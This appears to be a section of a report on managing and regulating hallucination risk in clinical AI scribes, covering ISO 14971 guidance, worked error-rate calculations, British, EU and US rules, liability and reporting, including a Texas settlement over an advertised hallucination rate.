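In 2023, BSI and AAMI, an American association for medical device technology, published *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (BS/AAMI 34971), which applies the same process to devices that learn from data. The guide gives examples of hazards and possible controls, particularly for risks that machine learning creates or increases, such as bias in the data. It adds no requirements to ISO 14971.

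AAMI's committee considered "overtrust" among the risks, Barbella (2023) reported. A maker therefore has to treat automation bias as a foreseeable cause of harm in its risk analysis. *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management*, an introduction to the guide by the software vendor Greenlight Guru, lists questions that the guide raises for makers, including how strongly the software's information influences the user. The maker of an AI scribe could answer that question by measuring how often clinicians leave false statements in its draft notes.

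In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning but excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). ISO 14971 still applies to those devices, but their makers have to work out for themselves how to handle hallucinations under it.

Some of the excluded guidance would suit generative AI anyway. The final draft circulated by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) recommends that the risk team include people trained in usability engineering who understand how users might misinterpret the output. It also advises makers to set a model's acceptance criteria before development, so that test results cannot influence the criteria.

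### The chain in numbers

The formula from the first section can show how much the different controls might achieve. Take 1,000 notes of 30 sentences each, with the rates that Asgari and colleagues found, 1.47% of sentences hallucinated and 44% of those major:

**30,000 × 0.0147 × 0.44 ≈ 194 major hallucinations**

| Controls | Checker removes (assumed) | Reviewers catch (assumed) | Major hallucinations reaching the record |
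|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | No checker | 50% | 97 |
| Review after training | No checker | 70% | 58 |
| Checker, then ordinary review | Two-thirds | 50% | 32 |
| Checker, then review after training | Two-thirds | 70% | 19 |

The gain from training is a guess, and the checker's effect comes from Tortus's tests on all unsupported passages, not just major errors.

The formula multiplies the shares of errors that get past each step, so halving any one share halves the total. The uncertainty in the total therefore comes mostly from the share that reviewers miss, which is the least certain. In earlier evidence, the share of errors that reviewers caught ranged from about 30% in AI-drafted messages to 88% in speech recognition notes. Without a checker, 136 major errors would reach the record if reviewers caught 30%, and 23 if they caught 88%.

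Results for checkers span a slightly narrower range. Masimov and colleagues' checker found as few as 36% of confirmed hallucinations in one run, while Tortus's checker removed about 86% of unsupported passages in simulated consultations. If reviewers then caught half of the remaining errors, between 14 and 62 would reach the record. These ranges come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

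The choice between a checker and training depends much less on how many errors reviewers catch than on how many the checker removes. A checker that removes two-thirds of the errors leaves 65 before any review, fewer than the 97 that get past ordinary review without a checker. Reviewers then need to catch only 10% of those 65 to match the 58 that remain with training alone. If the checker removed only 40% of errors, it would do no better than the assumed training.

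Training also prevents fewer errors once a checker is in place. In the table it saves 39 without the checker and 13 with it.

### How SmartGuideline's team scored risk

AutoMedica's team used a much simpler calculation to compare SmartGuideline with GPT-4o. According to the MHRA's pilot report, the team scored hallucinations and omissions for likelihood and severity, citing ISO 14971.

| System | Error | Likelihood | Severity |
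|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | Hallucination (none in 436 answers) | 1 | 1 |
| SmartGuideline | Omission (1.1%) | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Hallucination (5.3%) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Omission (0.7%) | 2 | 1 |

The team multiplied each system's highest likelihood by its highest severity. They rated SmartGuideline's score of 2 (2 × 1) as low clinical risk and GPT-4o's score of 9 (3 × 3) as high.

The scale is coarse, and its numbers are ranks, so a score of 9 does not mean four and a half times the risk of a score of 2. Small changes in definition can also change a system's score substantially. Only seven of GPT-4o's answers (1.6%) contained factual errors. If that rate were given a likelihood of 2, as the 1.1% omission rate was, GPT-4o's score would fall from 9 to 6.

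The severity score of 1 for SmartGuideline's hallucinations is harder to defend. The team chose 1 because it observed no hallucinations, but severity should describe the harm if one occurred. A false dose is equally dangerous from either system. With a severity of 3, SmartGuideline's hallucinations would score 3 (1 × 3). However, the team's rule would combine that severity with the likelihood of an omission and produce a 6 (2 × 3), which describes neither error. Makers can avoid this problem by assessing different hazardous situations as separate risks, as Van Vroonhoven advises.

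The team also treated omissions as nearly harmless, reasoning that when a system gives no answer, there is no information to base a decision on and therefore no clinical risk. That is plausible if the doctor opens the guideline instead, but less so if the tool wrongly replies that it lacks the information and the doctor concludes that no guidance exists. Some participants in the MHRA's workshop thought omissions could be as harmful as hallucinations.

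If omissions had a severity of 3, SmartGuideline would score 6. Its prototype failed to answer 8.5% of questions. A rate of about 5% was already given a likelihood of 3, so the prototype would score at least 9, which is GPT-4o's score. The published comparison therefore depends heavily on one judgement about the severity of omissions, which the team did not test.

A more general problem is that these likelihoods describe wrong or missing answers, while ISO 14971 defines risk by the probability of harm. The scores don't account for whether a doctor would notice the error, and the workshop's participants thought current risk frameworks had the same gap. A maker could fill it by including in *P1* a measured rate at which doctors catch errors, but a score that only multiplies two ranks has no place for that rate.

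### Claiming credit for training in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The nearest equivalent in ISO 14971 is the risk management file, which should let a reader trace each hazard through the analysis and controls to the residual risk.

A testable claim in a safety case might be that "GPs who have taken the one-hour course catch at least 60% of the major hallucinations that the checker misses, at normal working speed and six months after the course". A weaker claim would be that "trained clinicians review every note, so the risk from hallucinations is low", which gives no catch rate and could be made even if the course had no effect.

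To support it, the maker would need a trial of training like the one outlined earlier, with planted errors of the kind the checker misses. The 60% should be the lower end of the confidence interval, and the maker should set the required figure before seeing the results.

The maker would then have to show that the result applies to the product's actual users. If untrained clinicians catch 50% of errors and trained ones catch 70%, but a fifth of users never take the course, users catch 66% on average. A new model or specialty could change the kinds of errors that occur, so the safety case should list the changes that would require a new test.

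Monitoring after release can show whether clinicians still review carefully under ordinary working pressure. Another project in the MHRA's pilot monitored AI use at two hospital sites and found a pattern of over-reliance at one. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience level all contributed, and a test in a quiet room would miss most of these.

The maker should also recalculate the residual risk without credit for training, to see whether the safety case depends on it. Suppose the maker's limit is 40 major errors per 1,000 notes. In the worked example, the checker and ordinary review leave 32, so the product passes without the course. To stay within the limit, reviewers must catch at least 38% of the errors the checker leaves. If they catch only 30%, as in the experiment with draft messages, 45 errors reach the record and the product fails. The maker would then need evidence that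 training raises the catch rate to 38%, or a checker that removes 71% of errors instead of 67%.

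## What regulators and health services require of makers and users

No general rule in Great Britain, the European Union or the United States requires the maker of a clinical AI product to publish its hallucination rate. Regulators control what makers claim about a product and, if it is a medical device, how they manage its risks. Regulators mostly leave clinicians to check individual outputs.

| Product | Labelling | Training | Who answers for an uncorrected error | Hallucination rate |
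|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only documents, NHS in England | Outside device law | The NHS organisation | Usually the NHS organisation | No duty to publish |
| Medical device, Great Britain | Purpose, warnings and directions for safe use | The NHS organisation, including any training the maker considers essential for safety | Usually the NHS organisation; sometimes the maker | No duty to publish |
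| Medical device, EU | Purpose, performance, remaining risks and any special training needed | Makers and users share duties | Provider under national law; maker if the product is defective | High-risk AI must come with accuracy figures |
| Medical device, US | Adequate directions for use | Mostly the provider | Mostly the clinician or provider, under state law | No duty to publish, but advertised rates must not mislead |

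### Which scribes Britain treats as medical devices

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The maker must supply the information people need to use the device safely, taking into account users' training and knowledge. The regulations predate generative AI and set no limit on hallucinations. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

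Many scribes fall outside these rules. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) gives five examples of products that are not medical devices. They transcribe a consultation, summarise it, sort its contents into fields such as a medication list, suggest codes for conditions named aloud, or draft a letter or discharge summary. In every example a clinician reviews the output, and the maker does not intend the product to add clinical advice.

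The scribe in the invented ramipril consultation would be exempt. It would become a device if its maker added an "insights" button that suggested losartan, even with an on-screen warning that the feature does not replace ordinary diagnosis. A scribe that only summarises is also a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The MHRA says that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, although it expects makers to design against them. A scribe that sometimes adds a referral nobody discussed can therefore stay outside device law. Such additions may be common. Using a broad definition, Tortus found that 39% of real notes produced with its checker off contained unsupported content that might sway a decision.

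The guidance reversed earlier advice. In the summer of 2025, the MHRA recommended that GPs use only registered medical devices, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. Under NHS England's guidance at the time, a scribe that used generative AI to summarise was likely to be a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers also had to register their scribes in Class I, the lowest-risk class, to join NHS England's supplier registry.

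Class I registration was a weak check, because makers declare their own compliance and nobody verifies the stated purpose when they register. But device law requires the maker of a device to monitor it after release and report serious incidents to the MHRA, duties it does not place on the maker of an exempt scribe.

Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, says in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* that a clear line will speed up the use of lower-risk tools that reduce administrative work. The Royal College of Physicians objects that an AI scribe does more than administration, because it selects what is important enough to include in the summary. The college also warns that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how their makers market them.

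### What the NHS asks of suppliers and hospitals

The NHS in England has its own safety standards for digital products, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 requires the supplier to assess the product's clinical safety and document the result in a safety case report. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the product to do the same for its own setting, and to produce a hazard log and a monitoring plan.

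The supplier's and hospital's assessments cover different parts of the same risk. For example, the supplier could examine how often the software writes a false allergy line and whether its checker removes it. The hospital would need to consider whether clinics leave enough time for review, and what happens if the false line contradicts an allergy already in the patient's record.

Training is mainly the hospital's job. The third version of NHS England's scribing guidance, also dated 29 July 2026, suggests teaching staff how to speak for accurate transcription and reminding them to correct the output. It also advises planning to retrain staff when the product changes. If the scribe is a medical device, users must receive any training the maker has identified as necessary for safety. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, may look for evidence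 that staff have been trained.

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA to NHS leaders, makes users responsible for validating anything they rely on for patient care. Boards should check that staff know the outputs may be wrong and that reporting arrangements are clear. Contracts should let the hospital audit performance, including when the supplier updates the model. An update can change the pattern of errors, as in the small intensive care study where the newer Claude model omitted less but appeared to hallucinate more.

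Hospitals can ask suppliers about error rates but may struggle to judge the answers. NHS England advises hospitals to find out what evidence a supplier has on errors and omissions, including from tests with clinicians. Its registry holds suppliers' evidence, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that entries are complete. Suppliers may also report error rates in different units, which hospitals cannot compare directly.

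### Who answers for an error that nobody corrected

Suppose the GP signs "no known drug allergies" and the patient later has a serious reaction to amoxicillin. In a negligence claim, the court would ask whether the GP's review met the standard of care. Under the Bolam test, the review generally meets that standard if a responsible body of doctors would accept it as proper. A later case, Bolitho, lets the court reject professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

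The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies, and NHS trusts that use AI owe patients a duty of care that they cannot delegate.

The courts have not yet settled how carefully a doctor must read an AI draft. Because the Bolam test depends on professional practice, the standard could change as doctors' habits change. A GP who signs a draft without reading the allergy line will be hard to defend if most GPs check it. If skimming becomes normal, other doctors might testify that it is acceptable, and the court would have to decide whether that view is logical. Official advice would count against that view. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, tells clinicians in its *Guidance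 on scheme coverage and liability issues* always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision.

NHS Resolution considers a claim involving AI far more likely to be made against the NHS organisation than against the developer. Its schemes cover NHS clinical work that involves AI, including when staff use AI without approval while treating NHS patients as part of their job. They do not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence.

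Recovering the money from the supplier may be difficult. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors in legal cases, argues in New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* that the law does not clearly define AI systems as products. As a result, clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system. NHS Resolution adds that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, which matters because a false allergy could stay in a record for years. It advises NHS bodies to require adequate indemnity cover from the manufacturer and to agree in the contract how they would recover the cost of a claim.

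NHS Resolution says that training records can help an organisation when it faces a claim, as can records of which version of a tool was in use and why a clinician followed or overrode its advice. A hospital therefore has a legal reason to train staff even if nobody knows whether the training helps them catch errors.

### Why few errors reach the reporting schemes

The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, best known for reports of side effects from medicines, also takes reports about software and AI. In 2025 the agency asked GPs to report suspected inaccuracies as well as actual harm. Pulse reported that a search of the database had found no adverse incidents involving AI scribes.

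That is weak evidence of how often scribes make mistakes. At the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 2.5% of drafts as containing a hallucination with serious potential for harm. One GP commented under the Pulse article that an AI note is a first draft, and that doctors do not report themselves for mistakes they correct in their own drafts. The scheme's definition of an adverse incident partly supports this view, because it requires an event that caused or almost caused injury, or affected diagnosis or treatment.

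Clinicians may see no reason to report an error they have corrected, and they cannot report one they miss. The reporting scheme therefore receives mainly errors that someone discovers later, perhaps after a patient has been harmed and a colleague has traced the cause to an AI scribe.

How to report a problem also depends on whether the product is a medical device. NHS England tells organisations to report concerns about medical devices through Yellow Card, and safety concerns through local systems that feed a national NHS database. Concerns about a scribe that is not a medical device would naturally go through the local systems. A clinician who finds a false sentence is unlikely to know whether the scribe is a medical device.

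### Proposals to limit and disclose hallucination rates

Some experts at a workshop in February 2025 suggested stricter rules that would sort uses of language models into three tiers, according to the MHRA's report. In "no-go areas", where errors could be severe, a model should never work without human oversight. Clinical documentation and summaries were in "caution zones", which need close supervision. Administrative support, research assistance and patient engagement were "safe zones". Counting patient engagement as safe seems too generous, since a wrong reply to a patient about their medicines can do as much harm as a wrong note.

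The participants also wanted regulators to require user education, including on how to report errors. They suggested setting an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitoring the actual rate afterwards. They said makers should disclose their systems' hallucination and omission rates and the conditions that make errors more likely, for instance in a model card, a short standard description of an AI system. The MHRA says the workshop report is not formal policy.

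A limit would need an agreed definition and unit, and a large enough audit. The supplier Accurx says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that it reviews a random sample of notes every month. Suppose the limit were 2% of notes with a serious hallucination, and a scribe's true rate were 4%. An audit of 50 notes would find one or none, and so pass the scribe, about 40% of the time:

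**0.96^50 + 50 × 0.04 × 0.96^49 ≈ 0.40**

With 500 notes, the chance of passing would fall to about 1%. Even that assumes the auditors find every serious hallucination.

The MHRA's Phase 2 report describes Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool for discharge summaries. Its developers monitor the hallucination rate and completeness, among other measures. Under their change plan, an update such as a new prompt or model cannot go ahead if the results miss set thresholds. The project also found that scoring by a language model was not enough on its own and that clinicians needed to calibrate it.

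#### Treating oversight as something to measure

The Phase 2 report also observes that reviewers may check less carefully as a product proves reliable, so a maker should not assume that human oversight stays equally effective throughout a product's life. The MHRA recommends that makers validate their oversight arrangements and monitor whether these remain meaningful. Approved bodies, which certify higher-risk devices, should consider how to assess this over time, and the MHRA should consider guidance on how to prove that oversight works.

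These recommendations are "for consideration", not formal policy, and do not specify which measure to use. Workshop participants suggested review time and the amount of editing as indirect signs of attention, though both also fall when drafts improve.

The experts who advised the programme disagreed about how accurate a scribe should be. Some wanted fewer than one error in 100 for automated transcription, while clinicians said they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own. It is reasonable to compare a scribe with current practice, but the comparison should include review of both the scribe's notes and the doctor's, because doctors writing their own notes know what happened, while a scribe's mistakes have to be caught by someone reading text they didn't write.

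### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The MHRA published the commission's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September. The recommendations draw on evidence from more than 12,000 people. They are not law, and a cross-government response is to follow.

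According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants new models to start under close supervision and then qualify for fuller authorisation. It also recommends continuous monitoring and a public search tool for safety information about AI devices, including adverse incidents. The tool would not show how often models hallucinate, because incident reports leave out notes without errors and notes whose errors nobody noticed.

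HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a proposal that contracts between makers and healthcare providers set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a product is in use. The Commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, more oversight of some products that makers now place in Class I themselves, and fines for makers that break the law. A new definition could bring some exempt scribes back under device law, depending on the government's response.

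### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the maker intends for the device. It ranks risk controls in the same order as ISO 14971, with safety information and training last. The instructions for use must cover the device's purpose, performance, remaining risks and any special training users need. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it.

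The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties for it. Article 13 requires instructions that explain to the organisation using the system how accurate it is and when it may fail. Article 15 requires the maker to state the accuracy measures in those instructions. This comes closest to requiring makers to disclose a hallucination rate, but they must give the figures only to users and need not publish them, and the Act does not require them to measure hallucinations per note.

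Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. Article 4, which also covers systems that are not high-risk, requires makers and organisations that use AI to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff.

The EU AI Act originally applied companies' AI literacy duty from February 2025 and the high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties for medical devices to August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed removing the literacy duty from companies and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

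The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which is making European liability law clearer than Britain's on this point. A patient harmed by defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 could claim against its maker without proving negligence. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, and the maker might argue that an error in a draft meant for review does not by itself make the software defective.

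### The United States

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and is not meant to rely primarily on them. The FDA issued revised guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The law does not exclude generative AI from the exemption, but a model would not qualify if it gave a recommendation without a basis the health professional could check. A separate exemption covers software for administrative support.

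The exemption depends on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not require evidence that professionals do so successfully. In the trial with planted diagnostic errors, ChatGPT's wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though they could also consult ordinary medical references.

Some states regulate what patients are told about the use of AI. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to include a notice and instructions for reaching a human in any message about a patient's clinical information that generative AI writes. The notice isn't required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. But reviewing physicians in the experiment with draft replies missed most of the planted errors, so a patient could receive a message that contains an error and doesn't disclose that AI wrote it.

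#### The Texas settlement over an advertised rate

Texas has used consumer protection law to challenge a company's advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, of Dallas, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. The company settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

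The settlement imposed no fine. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must define the measure and explain the calculation, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses, the product's limits and any training needed to use it properly. These terms bind only Pieces, but a hospital could demand the same from any supplier.

A severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000 outputs is hard to prove. To be 95% confident of it, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute per output. A company could also lower its reported rate by defining "severe" more narrowly, without changing any summaries.

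### The disagreement over relying on clinician review

Regulators have good reasons to keep a clinician in charge of the final text. The clinician may remember what the patient said, can ask again if something is unclear, and has professional duties that software does not. According to the MHRA, the Health Foundation's research for the Commission found that the public regards human oversight as a critical condition for using AI in healthcare. Requiring near-perfect output before allowing any scribe would also delay tools that may produce better notes than tired doctors do.

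Critics reply that the rule relies most on the least certain safeguard, the clinician's own check of the note. The Royal College of Physicians expects the July guidance to shift responsibility for inaccurate notes onto individual clinicians and trusts. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ's *AI scribes* say that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. They also point out that some scribes compress the recording and discard sound before transcribing it, and that doctors can't recover the lost sound by reading the note carefully.

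Sarah Townley of Medical Protection uses the term "liability sink" for a clinician who takes the blame when AI goes wrong. In Healthcare Management, she welcomes the Commission's recognition of this risk but regrets that it made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Her organisation would give responsibility for a risk to whoever can best control it. If the software wrote a false allergy in a draft, the maker would be responsible for how often that error occurs, the hospital for the time and training it gives reviewers, and the clinician for reading the draft with reasonable care.

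If hospitals pay for nearly every uncorrected error, a maker gains from reducing hallucinations mainly when buyers can see the difference, and buyers rarely have hallucination rates they can compare. If the maker shared the cost, it would have a direct reason to improve the software. It might also reduce hallucinations by having the software leave out more information, unless courts treated harmful omissions the same way.

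The two sides could agree on clinician review if someone were required to show that it works. British rules are currently weakest where review matters most. Device law exempts documentation scribes partly because a clinician will check their output, so it does not require their makers to test whether clinicians catch the errors. The NHS safety standards still apply, and a hospital could use them to ask for a test with planted errors before it signs a contract.
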